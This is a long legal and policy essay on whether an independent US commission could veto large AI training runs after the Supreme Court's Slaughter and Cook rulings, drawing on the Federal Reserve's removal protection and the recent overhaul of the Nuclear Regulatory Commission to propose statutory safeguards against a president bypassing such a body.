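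The Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that sues regulators on behalf of businesses, gives a modern example in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (Caruso, 2026). The Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued Leachco, a small Oklahoma company and one of the group's clients, for four years over an alleged product hazard. An administrative law judge sided with the company. The commission eventually dropped the case, but first it vacated the judge's ruling, so other companies could not rely on it. Leachco's treatment may well have been unfair, but it is very unlikely to decide a presidential election. Voters choose a president on many issues, and most licensing decisions would be too small or too technical to affect the result.

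Protecting commissioners from the president may also just move power to Congress, which controls their budgets and can summon them to hearings. Roberts supported this point with a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices. *The Contested Removal Power* (Alvis 2019) describes independent commissions as a favourite tool of Congress. An AI commission would face this pressure too. For example, a senator on the committee that funds it might press its members to approve a project in the senator's home state.

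This objection is serious for ordinary regulation, because Congress would gain influence without having to take responsibility. It has less force for a compute veto meant to stop one person from seizing power, because Congress has 535 voting members who belong to rival parties and compete with one another. It would be improper for a senator to win a licence for a local data centre, but that senator would still be very far from controlling the army and the police.

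Commissioners whom the president cannot dismiss also make the government's promises more credible. Suppose a president promises to judge every developer's application by the same safety rules. Before spending billions of dollars on a data centre, a company has to consider whether the president would keep that promise if the company later supported the opposition. The company can rely on the promise more if protected commissioners decide on its application. The drawback is that a later and better president cannot remove those commissioners, even if they turn out to be bad at the job.

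A larger problem is that elections hold a president accountable only if another fair one follows. A second-term president cannot run again, though voters may still punish the president's party. A leader who plans to use AI to stay in power does not expect voters to have a free choice. Even a fair election may come years after a training run has finished.

Driesen (2021) argues in *Making Appointment the Means of Presidential Removal of Officers* that Andrew Jackson, Andrew Johnson, Richard Nixon and Donald Trump all weakened legal limits on the presidency by removing officials and replacing them with their own choices. Some supporters of presidential control share this concern. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Slaughter* that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". According to Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026), Prakash has more recently warned of growing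 executive power and a culture of presidential lawlessness.

Defenders of the theory can reply that Congress and the courts still restrain a president who controls every agency. They can add that removal protection works only on a president who obeys court orders, which a leader may not do during a coup. This second point is true, and it limits what any commission can do. But a leader must acquire the AI system before using it, and at that stage he may still need the cooperation of companies, officials and judges who expect him to follow the law. The unlawful dismissal of a commissioner would at least warn them.

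### A training run for national defence

Suppose the president believes that a foreign rival is months away from building an AI model that could disable American military networks. He orders a defence contractor to train a similar model. The commission votes three to two to veto the training run because the contractor has no reliable way to shut the model down.

Article II makes the president commander in chief, so this is the hardest case for an independent commission. The dissenters in Slaughter's Supreme Court case kept the limit on removal protection in war and foreign affairs that Justice Kagan had accepted in *Seila Law*, so that protection might have failed here even if Slaughter had won.

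This does not mean the president may train any model he considers useful for defence. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and fund the armed forces and to make rules for them. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills to keep up production during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress could probably refuse to pay for a military training run, or forbid certain kinds by statute. The constitutional problem arises when Congress leaves the decision to officials the commander in chief cannot dismiss.

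The design argument for full presidential control rests on secrecy, speed and responsibility. The commissioners might not know everything the intelligence services know, and nobody would hold them responsible for losing a war. But a foreign threat is also the most obvious excuse for a leader who wants a powerful model to use at home. Because the evidence would be secret, neither voters nor most of Congress could tell whether the threat was real.

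The length of a training run weakens the argument from speed. A military officer may have minutes to respond to a missile, but a two-week review adds little to a run that takes three months. A refusal that nobody can overturn is harder to defend, since it would let three commissioners overrule an elected president on a question of national survival. If Congress could overrule the commission, a president with a real emergency could appeal to Congress, and a president making a false claim of one would have to persuade more people. Congress might still act too slowly or make the wrong choice.

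### A commission that serves the industry

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it is supposed to regulate. The largest AI developers would have plenty of opportunities to capture a commission, because they employ many of the engineers who can judge an application and could offer commissioners well-paid jobs later. A captured commission might demand safety tests that only those developers can afford, then reject smaller competitors for failing to carry them out.

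Protection from the president did not make William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 ruling, independent of politics or business. In a U.S. Supreme Court opinion, Gorsuch describes him as a former congressman whose main qualifications were loyalty to the Republican Party and perhaps close connections with the lumber industry of the north-west. An FTC investigation had recently given that industry bad publicity.

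If the president could dismiss commissioners at will, he could remove a captured majority in a day. With removal protection he would need a cause, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never precisely defined the usual statutory causes. He could surely remove a commissioner for taking a bribe, but not for sincerely believing that only the largest companies can train advanced models safely. He would have to wait for terms to end, and presidents have taken 26 months on average to appoint a majority. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measured, frontier training compute would increase more than thirtyfold in that time, and the blocked companies might never catch up.

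This harms others as well as the companies, because a leader who wins over the only developer left at the frontier gains exclusive access to its models.

But presidents can be captured too. Without removal protection, a large developer that wanted to block its rivals would only need to win over the president, who could then dismiss any commissioner who objected. At-will removal reduces capture only when the president is more honest than the commission. Judicial review is a narrower remedy that does not depend on the president's character. A rejected company could ask a court to examine the commission's reasons, and the judge could order a new decision without taking control of the commission's other cases. The lawsuit might take months, though, and judges would often have to rely on the commission's technical judgement.

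## Could an AI commission share the Federal Reserve's protection?

On the day the Supreme Court let the president dismiss FTC commissioners at will, it held that he may remove a Federal Reserve governor only for cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as the only exception so far to the rule that the president may remove senior executive officers at will. If an AI commission also qualified for the exception, its members could refuse a training run that the president wanted and stay in office. Congress might model a new commission on the Federal Reserve or give the Federal Reserve itself the veto over training runs.

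### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

Joe Biden appointed Lisa Cook to the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in 2022 and reappointed her in 2023 for a full term that ends in 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. In 2021, before she joined the board, Cook signed two mortgage agreements within two weeks, for homes in Michigan and Georgia. Each stated that the home would be her main residence for a year, and lenders often charge less for a main residence. Less than half an hour after Pulte's post, Donald Trump wrote online that Cook "must resign, now!!!" Five days later he sent her a letter of dismissal. No president had tried to remove a governor since Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913.

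Cook denies fraud, and her lawyers have called the matter an "inadvertent error" (Rugaber 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). Reuters found other documents for the Georgia loan that described the property as a vacation home (Brookings, *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook*). Cook says Trump wanted her out because she would not set interest rates to suit him.

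Cook sued, and a district judge ordered the board to keep her on while the case proceeded. An appeals court refused to suspend that order. The Supreme Court heard arguments in January 2026 and, on 29 June, also refused to suspend it, by five votes to four, in *Trump v. Cook*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three justices who dissented in *Slaughter*. Cook therefore remained a governor throughout.

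### What a president must show

The government argued that courts may not review a president's finding of cause, that "cause" covers any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, and that even a wrongly dismissed governor must stay out of office while she sues. Roberts replied that accepting any one of these arguments would in effect let the president dismiss governors at will.

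Roberts also rejected Cook's argument that "cause" meant only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the job, which would have excluded anything she did in 2021. He left the full definition for later but required a "substantial threshold". Judges must consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. The key issue is whether the misconduct shows "an unfitness for the place" or merely gives the president an excuse to find someone "more congenial". Judges should defer to the president on this, but they need not be naive about his motives.

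Suppose a member of an AI commission had the same protection and voted against the president's training run. A month later, the White House discovered that she had understated her debts on a loan application ten years earlier. Under the test in *Cook*, a judge could ask whether that makes her unfit to assess training runs, and whether the timing suggests a pretext. The president would have a much better case for removing her if she had secretly owned shares in one of the applicants.

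A governor is also entitled to a hearing before the president decides. The Federal Reserve Act does not mention one, but Roberts relied on two decisions, from 1901 and 1903, which stated that notice and a hearing are essential before removing an official with a fixed term. At a minimum, the president must explain the evidence, give the governor some way to respond and set a deadline. The exchange can be entirely in writing, and the president need not change his mind afterwards. Trump's post, which linked to a news article about Pulte's letter, did not meet this minimum.

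Congress would be unwise to rely on judges to infer a hearing requirement again. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in dissent that the officials in both of those old cases had lost, and that dozens of other statutes explicitly require a hearing.

The majority answered the government's third argument by holding that a court may keep a governor in office during a lawsuit if she would probably win it. This holding could be the most useful part of the ruling for anyone who holds a compute veto, because a training run may finish long before a lawsuit does. It also doesn't depend on anything specific to central banking. If Congress can validly protect some other official from removal, that official could ask for the same kind of order and cite the same two old cases to claim a hearing. The high threshold for cause is harder to apply to other agencies, because Roberts derived it from the Federal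 Reserve's own history and role.

### The second attempt

The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations were sufficient cause to remove Cook. Roberts wrote in footnote 8 that the ruling did not stop Trump from trying again with proper procedure, and Trump vowed the same day to "take appropriate action immediately", according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*. In August 2026 Trump notified Cook that he was again considering removing her.

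On 9 October Trump set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" to question her in private at the White House and publish a transcript. Its members are his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, his choice for labour secretary, Keith Sonderling, and Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. William Howard Taft also convened a "committee of inquiry" before dismissing two members of a board that valued imports, and Roberts had mentioned Taft's committee as an example of a more formal process than the law requires.

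Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased", according to ABC News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). On 6 November both sides asked the district judge to pause the lawsuit until after the hearing, which the White House had by then moved to 14 December, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). On 17 November Cook declined to attend, and her lawyer described the committee as a façade for a decision Trump had already made. The administration has threatened to proceed without her and said the committee may draw "adverse inferences" from her absence, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

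The ruling did not require a neutral panel, and all three members owe their positions to the president who wants to remove Cook, so the hearing itself gives her little protection. Much more depends on what judges do afterwards. According to Brookings, the Court left open whether judges must accept the committee's findings of fact, and whether they will still keep a governor in office during a lawsuit once some kind of hearing has taken place. If the answers favour the president, a hearing before his own advisers could make a dismissal easier to defend.

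Even so, the protection has kept Cook in office for more than fifteen months since Trump's letter. She is one of the twelve officials who vote on interest rates, and in September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised rates although Trump wanted them lower. An AI commissioner who stayed in office that long could vote on several generations of models.

### The argument from the early banks

The government had not challenged the constitutionality of the governors' protection, but Thomas did in his dissent. Roberts answered him with a short history of American central banking.

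During the Revolutionary War the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. In Roberts's account, Congress realised that it had to restrain itself, so it created the Bank of North America, which had public duties but whose directors answered only to private stockholders. In 1791 the First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States on similar lines. Alexander Hamilton thought private directors were essential because they could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". He also feared that even suspicion of political manipulation would ruin the bank's credit.

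The First Bank's charter lapsed in 1811. Severe financial instability followed the War of 1812, and in 1816 Congress chartered the Second Bank. The president appointed five of its 25 directors. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the bank's charter in 1832. The country then went through five financial panics before Congress created the Federal Reserve.

Roberts concluded from this that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy. He accepted that the Federal Reserve is more powerful than the early banks, but thought it preserved the founders' balance in a much more complex economy.

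### Comparing the two bodies

An AI commission could copy some of the Federal Reserve's distinctive features more easily than others.

| Feature | Federal Reserve | AI commission | Could Congress copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding-era ancestry | First Bank (1791) and Second Bank (1816) | No obvious counterpart | No |
| Private regional banks | Twelve, owned by commercial banks, whose representatives help set interest rates | Regional bodies owned by AI developers | In form, at a high risk of capture |
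| Own budget | Sets it without congressional control | Fees from developers | Yes |
| Monetary function | Sets interest rates | None | No |

The features that Congress could copy, the budget and the private banks, are the less important ones. Roberts discussed them when he explained why "cause" should be hard to show. He relied mainly on the early banks and on monetary policy when he considered whether the protection is constitutional.

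A separate budget could even count against an AI commission, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's did in *Seila Law*. Commercial banks own the regional reserve banks. Copying that arrangement has a different drawback, because the closest equivalent would make the largest AI developers part-owners of the body that licenses them and their rivals.

### Copying the form

*A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, draft of 15 April 2026) proposes a Federal AI Safety Commission that imitates the Federal Reserve. Its seven members would serve staggered 14-year terms and be removable only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No party could hold more than four seats. Fees from AI developers would fund the commission, so Congress could not threaten its budget. The members would elect their own chair, which goes further than the Federal Reserve's design. The commission would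 certify advanced models before public release, but Congress would have to extend that authority to cover training runs.

A two-term president would eventually appoint four of the seven members, as at the Federal Reserve, even though Lumiere chose 14-year terms so that no president could appoint a majority.

The larger problem is that Lumiere relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Court overruled about eleven weeks later. The draft had conceded that a constitutional amendment would be necessary if commissioners lost their protection from removal. *Cook* does not change that conclusion, because a licensing commission with seven seats, long terms and separate funding would still have no monetary function and no predecessor like the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791.

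Without valid removal protection, some of the features borrowed from the Federal Reserve would be useless or even harmful. A president could dismiss members until those who remained elected the chair he preferred. Fee funding would become dangerous, because a commission under his control would no longer need money from Congress. A drafter who copies the Federal Reserve should therefore make fee funding depend on the removal protection, so that the commission returns to annual funding from Congress if a court strikes the protection down.

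### Giving the veto to the Federal Reserve

If a new commission cannot acquire the Federal Reserve's status, Congress might let the seven governors vote on training runs. The governors already have the protection, and the board already regulates private companies.

Roberts seems to have anticipated attempts to give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers. In footnote 6 he wrote that the Court upheld the Federal Reserve "with its existing enforcement authorities" and did not suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The Court did not expressly forbid such powers, but it did not approve them either.

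The best argument for a connection is that the Federal Reserve has a legal duty to pursue maximum employment and stable prices. A very capable AI model could replace many workers and change what businesses charge, so whoever sets interest rates has reason to care when such models appear. But by the same reasoning, Congress could give the governors control over oil refineries, ports or immigration, and the limit in footnote 6 would mean very little. Brookings finds it unclear whether even hedge fund regulation would qualify, though it is a much closer case because it affects the supply of credit.

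Some of the board's present powers are hardly closer to monetary policy than a compute veto would be. For example, it caps the fees that banks may charge shops for debit-card payments. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in her dissent whether the Court was simply grandfathering such powers in. If so, the board keeps them partly because it already had them in June 2026, and that reason would not apply to a compute veto created later.

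If Congress gave the governors the veto anyway, a court might strike down the new power and leave the governors' protection alone, and nobody would hold the veto. Or it might follow the usual practice in removal cases, which is to strike down the protection and keep the power. The president could then dismiss governors at will and would gain control of interest rates as well as AI training. The first outcome is more likely, because the majority was anxious to avoid doubt about the Federal Reserve, but the second would be very harmful.

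A compromise that protected governors only in their monetary work would fail in practice. A governor has one seat, so a president who dismissed her over an AI licence would also remove her vote on interest rates. Brookings makes the same point about banking regulation, where a president could cite a regulatory disagreement when he really wanted cheaper credit.

Giving the veto to the Federal Reserve would be unwise even if the courts allowed it. The Federal Reserve has experience with banks and the economy, not with AI models or data centres. The veto would also give presidents, who already want lower interest rates, a second reason to fill the board with loyal governors.

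### Does the exception rest on a principle?

Critics on both sides of the Court think the exception is hard to justify. The majority first signalled it in May 2025, in the order that put Gwynne Wilcox and Cathy Harris out of office. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* reports that the order called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the first two national banks. Justice Elena Kagan answered in her dissent that the Federal Reserve's independence rested on the same legal foundation as the other commissions' independence, largely *Humphrey's Executor*. If the majority merely wanted to reassure the markets, she wrote, it could have followed that precedent. Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised a similar objection in *Slaughter*.

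Thomas agreed that the Federal Reserve resembles other agencies but concluded instead that its governors should be removable at will too. The board can fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules and can ban people from working in banking. The First and Second Banks had no such authority. Hamilton defended the First Bank as constitutional by arguing that its rules would concern only its own property. The people behind the 1913 act did not claim to be reviving the tradition of those banks. Paul Warburg, whom Thomas calls the act's architect, admired the German Reichsbank and compared American banking to that of the Medicis.

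By Roberts's own account, the president could remove the five directors of the Second Bank whom he appointed, which supports Thomas. The bank was independent because private stockholders chose the other twenty. The early banks are therefore good evidence that Congress may leave important financial decisions to people outside the government, but much weaker evidence that it may protect the president's own appointees from dismissal, as the Federal Reserve Act does.

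Roberts replied that the Court need not keep the central bank "trapped in amber", as long as it remains true to the principles behind the early banks. Kavanaugh added that long historical practice carries great weight in disputes over presidential power, and that leaving the question open could cause turmoil in the world economy. These are respectable reasons for leaving a central bank alone, but they do not explain why the same Court refused to give more weight to the FTC's 111 years of practice or the 91-year-old precedent that protected it. Barrett asked how history can support "both a categorical rule and a carveout". Brookings concludes that a majority made a policy judgement, because it thought presidential control of monetary policy would have unacceptable consequences.

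If that is right, defenders of an AI commission could argue that presidential control of a compute veto would have worse consequences than presidential control of interest rates. A president who lowers rates before an election may cause inflation, but one who monopolises advanced AI might never face another fair election. The Continental Congress gave up control of the currency because it could not trust itself with it, and Congress would be keeping the veto from the president for the same reason.

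To share the Federal Reserve's protection, an AI commission would need five votes on the Supreme Court. Sotomayor, Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented in *Slaughter* and would probably accept almost any exception to it. The most likely candidates for the other two votes are Roberts and Kavanaugh, who created the existing exception. But besides the danger of presidential control, both stressed how long the Federal Reserve had been independent and how much damage it would do to unsettle that now. A new AI commission would have no such record, and the first developer whose application it refused could challenge it within months. The president's lawyers conceded in *Cook* that the governors' protection was valid, but they seem very unlikely to concede the same for a commission that could block the president's own training runs.

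In *Slaughter*, Roberts refused to treat Congress's good reasons for removal protection as enough to justify it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for founding-era analogues when it considers removal protection for other officials. The Sinking Fund Commission of 1790 is the nearest candidate, but it did not issue licenses.

The early banks suggest a different institution: a mostly private corporation, chartered by Congress, that would own a large stock of AI chips and decide who could use them. Like the First Bank, it would control only its own property, and private stockholders would choose most of its directors, so the president could dismiss few of them. It could refuse to run a dangerous model for anyone, including the president. But it could not stop a developer who already owned enough chips, so it would hold a national veto only if it owned nearly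 all the chips that large training runs require.

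## What happened to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closest existing model for a commission that could veto large AI training runs. Since 2025 Donald Trump has dismissed one of its members, ordered it to rewrite its rules, and had the Department of Energy authorise new test reactors that the commission never licensed. This last step matters most for AI, because a leader who can bypass a licensing body does not need to control it.

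### How a reactor licence works

Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and decided which reactors were safe enough to run. These jobs conflicted, because every refusal held back the industry the agency was supposed to build up. Congress split the agency in 1974. According to Rowell and Mathews's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Congress left the promotion of nuclear power to the president, and the Department of Energy is now responsible for it. Congress gave safety standards and licensing to a new independent commission, because those decisions had gone badly under pressure from politicians and industry.

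A company that wants to build a reactor has to show how the design would keep people safe. The commission's engineers check the analysis, and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives a separate opinion on important cases. Opponents can ask for a hearing on specific points. The law requires "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. Because the company has to make the case, the commission can refuse a licence without proving the reactor is dangerous. In January 2022 it denied an application from Oklo, a Californian start-up, because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents.

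Delay has the same effect as refusal, since the company cannot start until the commission decides. Trump's main complaint is about delay. His order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), states that the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. High construction costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged utilities from building reactors, so the figures don't show how much of the decline was the commission's fault. But they gave the president a respectable reason to weaken it. An AI commission that took years over each application would face the same complaint much sooner, because AI models go out of date in months.

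### The overhaul since 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. It gives the commission at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep operating. Applicants pay the commission by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees. The commission would therefore lose money if a review ran late, but the reactor would not be approved by default.

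Trump also told the commission to cut staff, reduce the advisory committee to the minimum the law allows, and finish rewriting its regulations within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. It was to do this with the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. Within days the commission said that it "will comply with White House directives", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Trump wants wide-ranging NRC overhaul within 18 months* (2025). At that point Trump had not dismissed any of its members.

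Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chair whose term ran to 2029. The commission's statute listed the same causes for removal as the FTC's, but NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that the email to Hanson gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson said Trump had fired him "without cause", but he did not sue, so no court ruled on his dismissal. After *Slaughter*, a lawsuit would very probably fail.

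The dismissal allowed Republicans to take control of the commission sooner. With Hanson, Democrats held three of the five seats, and the first of their terms to expire was Bradley Crowell's, on 30 June 2027. Had Trump waited until then, he would have gained a Republican majority 29 months after taking office. Instead he put Ho Nieh in Hanson's seat. Annie Caputo, a Republican member, resigned in August 2025, and Doug Weaver replaced her. Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026) dates Weaver's swearing-in to 22 December 2025. His arrival gave Republicans a majority about 18 months before Crowell's term was due to end. On 8 January 2026, five weeks after Nieh joined, Trump made him chair.

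The staff changed too. Morgan Lewis describes the number of senior vacancies in 2025 as unprecedented. Ten senior posts still had no permanent holder in January 2026, including that of head of the office that regulates reactors.

Under Nieh, the commission has moved quickly through the list in Trump's order. In July 2026 it proposed to drop the rule that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit, and to use defined dose thresholds instead. In September it proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight, which gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, describes as applying to existing plants as well as new ones. Final rules began to follow in the autumn:

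- On 30 October the commission announced firm schedules for contested hearings. Most should now finish in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start while the staff are still reviewing the application, not afterwards.
- On 12 November it announced a rule narrowing the advisory committee's work to new kinds of reactor and other issues that matter for safety, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports. The phrase "truly novel or noteworthy" comes straight from Trump's order.

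Some members of Congress have objected to the pace. On 18 September Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that fund the commission, wrote to Nieh. In the letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They support a more efficient commission, but they doubt that it has studied the combined effect of so many changes. They made 17 requests, due within 15 days, including one for the commissioners' vote sheets and every formal objection from the commission's staff. Those papers would be the best evidence of whether anyone inside is resisting, but Murray and Kaptur belong to the minority party and cannot force the commission to provide them.

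### Reactors without a commission licence

On the day he ordered the commission's reform, Trump also signed Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025). It created a way for private companies to build and run test reactors with only the Energy Department's approval.

The legal basis is an exemption in the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress wrote when one agency both ran nuclear projects and licensed them. The Act, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2140*, requires no licence for facilities built or operated "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". "The Commission" meant the Atomic Energy Commission, which had no reason to license its own projects. The Energy Department has inherited the exemption. A separate clause exempts certain military reactors.

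In 1974 Congress saw part of the problem and gave the new commission authority over a list of government facilities "notwithstanding" the exemption (govinfo, *Licensing and related regulatory functions respecting selected Administration facilities*). The list includes demonstration reactors that feed an electric utility, or that are meant to demonstrate "the suitability for commercial application" of such a reactor. It does not include reactors built purely for research.

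Trump's order relies on that distinction. In it he "finds" that advanced reactors under the department's control are research projects as long as they do not sell electricity, and so fall outside Congress's list. The participants' own statements are hard to reconcile with this. The Department of Energy's *5 Fast Facts about DOE Reactor Authorization* (2026) describes the reactors as prototypes that can inform "full-scale commercial deployment". Deep Fission, one of the companies, intends its test reactor to become a commercial power plant licensed by the commission. A court could well decide that such a reactor is meant to demonstrate commercial suitability, and since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. But a ruling might come long after the reactor had started.

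The connection to the government can also be slight. Oklo built its test reactor, Groves, on private land in Texas and made or bought all the components itself, including the fuel.

The department's approval process resembles the commission's in some respects. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reports that companies must still produce a preliminary and a final safety analysis. The department says its safety requirements are fundamentally similar to the commission's, although it has cut the steps before construction from 17 to 11 and removed more than 900 of about 1,500 pages of guidance.

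The larger difference is that approval rests with the energy secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. Before the programme had any applicants, Trump told the secretary to approve at least three reactors, with the goal of starting them by 4 July 2026. The secretary must give each successful applicant a team to help it through the process. That team includes the officials with authority to approve or oppose the application, and every member reports directly to the secretary. The same agency therefore both promotes reactors and approves their safety, as was the case before 1974.

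The programme met its goal. The first two reactors reached criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, in June 2026. *Criticality for third US reactor ahead of 4 July deadline* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that a third followed on 1 July at Idaho National Laboratory. A fourth, built by Aalo Atomics, followed on 4 July, but it was a test at zero power, according to the Department of Energy (2026), so it proved much less than a working power plant would. Oklo announced a fifth, Groves, in early August. The company now had a reactor running without the commission's permission, four years after the commission had turned it down, though Groves is a low-power test reactor and not the power plant Oklo first applied to build.

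The results can then help a company get a commercial licence. A final rule the commission issued in October 2026, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, lets applicants cite an earlier authorisation by the Energy Department or the military as evidence that a design is safe. Trump's order had gone further, requiring the commission to look "solely" at risks from the new use and not to revisit those the other departments had already addressed. Under the final rule, applicants must still show that they meet the commission's requirements and explain any difference in design or site. The commission added this clarification after receiving 136 public comments, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

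### Is the commission still independent?

Rowell and Mathews call the commission a "normal" executive agency under direct presidential control, and they think a nuclear accident is now more likely than before *Slaughter*. Their argument is mainly about workload and incentives. The commission was already struggling with unfamiliar reactor designs and a new statute, and now any member who resists the president's timetable can expect to be fired, as Hanson was. The easiest course is therefore to approve whatever is submitted. They add that the companies have long relied on a cautious regulator and are often not used to analysing risks themselves.

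They do not claim an accident is inevitable. Courts can still overturn a licence that fails the statutory safety standard, though generalist judges know little about reactors and would usually act after the fact. Insurers could raise premiums for careless operators. The commissioners could put the statute above the president's wishes.

Nieh says they already do. He told a conference in June 2026 that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026). He accepts that the commission shares the administration's aim of faster licensing but denies that safety has suffered. In 2026 the commission granted a construction permit to TerraPower, which Bill Gates backs, and approved a factory for advanced reactor fuel. Nieh's supporters can also point out that Congress asked for faster reviews in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, and that the new hearing rule does not change the standards for a licence. Greg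 Halnon, who chairs the advisory committee, has welcomed the narrowing of its work.

The permits are weak evidence of independence, however, because the president wanted the commission to approve advanced reactors. The approvals may have been justified, but they don't show what the commission would do if its engineers found a serious flaw in a project that mattered to him. The October rule is better evidence for Nieh, because the commission kept a fuller review than the order had asked for. Even so, it has mostly carried out the programme in Trump's order.

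The critics' case is also incomplete, because no accident has followed and a commission that approves good designs faster is an improvement. Hanson's dismissal is more relevant to a compute veto, because it did not depend on any finding that he was wrong about safety.

### From reactors to training runs

Suppose Congress creates the five-member AI commission and, by analogy with nuclear power, exempts training runs carried out for the government. The exemption would let departments do research and the armed forces train models in secret, but a president could also train a powerful model for his own use under it.

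First, a department signs a contract with a friendly developer. The contract alone makes the run a government project, even if the developer uses its own chips, data centre and staff, as Oklo used its own land and fuel. Next, the president declares that the run is research, which he could say of almost any frontier model because developers rarely know what a new model can do until they have trained it. The department's own reviewers, who answer to a secretary the president can dismiss, approve the plan.

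The commission never receives an application, so the president doesn't need loyal members to force the run through. The members' term lengths and removal protections therefore make no difference.

If the commission's failure to act counts as refusal, the president can also delay private developers by leaving seats empty, which gives the exempt developer a lead.

A research exemption would also do more damage in AI than in nuclear power. After a test reactor proves a design, someone must still build the power plants, whereas a training run produces the finished model, which the developer can copy to other data centres in hours. The ban on selling electricity somewhat limits what a company can do with an exempt reactor. A ban on selling access to an exempt model would not hinder a president who wanted it for surveillance or cyber attacks, because those uses don't require selling it.

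If the developer later wanted to sell the model, it could apply to the commission and cite the department's tests as evidence of safety. The commissioners could refuse the application, but it would be too late to prevent the model's creation.

### What the statute would have to say

In 1974 Congress closed part of the gap in nuclear licensing by listing the government reactors that needed a licence, but this left room for argument about anything not on the list. An AI statute should instead set a general rule with a few narrow exceptions. Its central sentence might read: "No person, including any federal agency or contractor, may begin a training run above the threshold without a licence, whatever the purpose of the run and notwithstanding any other law."

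The words about purpose, such as "research" and "demonstration", are the most important because they depend on what someone says they intend, whereas a regulator can count arithmetic operations. If the duty to apply depends only on the size of the run, a presidential finding that the run is research does not remove that duty.

Four further provisions would make that sentence harder to evade:

1. Only the commission may grant an exemption, by a recorded vote and for one run at a time. There is a partial precedent in the nuclear rules. Some contractors may handle nuclear material without a licence only when the commission itself determines that they qualify, under a regulation that FindLaw reproduces.
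2. No department may spend money on an unlicensed run, and no data centre may host one, even under a government contract. The owner of the chips would then break the law by cooperating, which gives someone outside the government a reason to refuse.
3. Approval by another department may not replace any part of the commission's review. Anyone who wants to train an exempt model further, or sell access to it, must apply as if nobody had examined it before.
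4. Rival developers and members of Congress may sue to stop an unlicensed run. Executive Order 14301, like most such orders, states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so the right to sue has to come from the statute. Even then, the courts might not let members of Congress sue unless the run had harmed them personally.

Military training runs remain the hardest to include. But the commander in chief can now dismiss the commissioners, so Congress could require a licence for military runs with less legal risk than before *Slaughter*. The commissioners and a few of their staff would need security clearances, and the statute would have to let them hear these applications in secret.

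For the same reason, the requirement would constrain a president less than it would have before June 2026. He would still have to dismiss commissioners publicly and, unless his allies already made up a quorum, wait for the Senate to confirm replacements. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about six months passed between Hanson's dismissal and the arrival of the third Republican.

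## How can a leader control commissioners without dismissing them?

If commissioners remain protected from removal, as Federal Reserve governors and central bankers in some other countries still are, a leader who wants to decide which AI models get trained must influence the commissioners or bypass them. Most of the evidence on how leaders do this comes from central banks, because politicians have pressured them for decades and economists have tried to measure the results.

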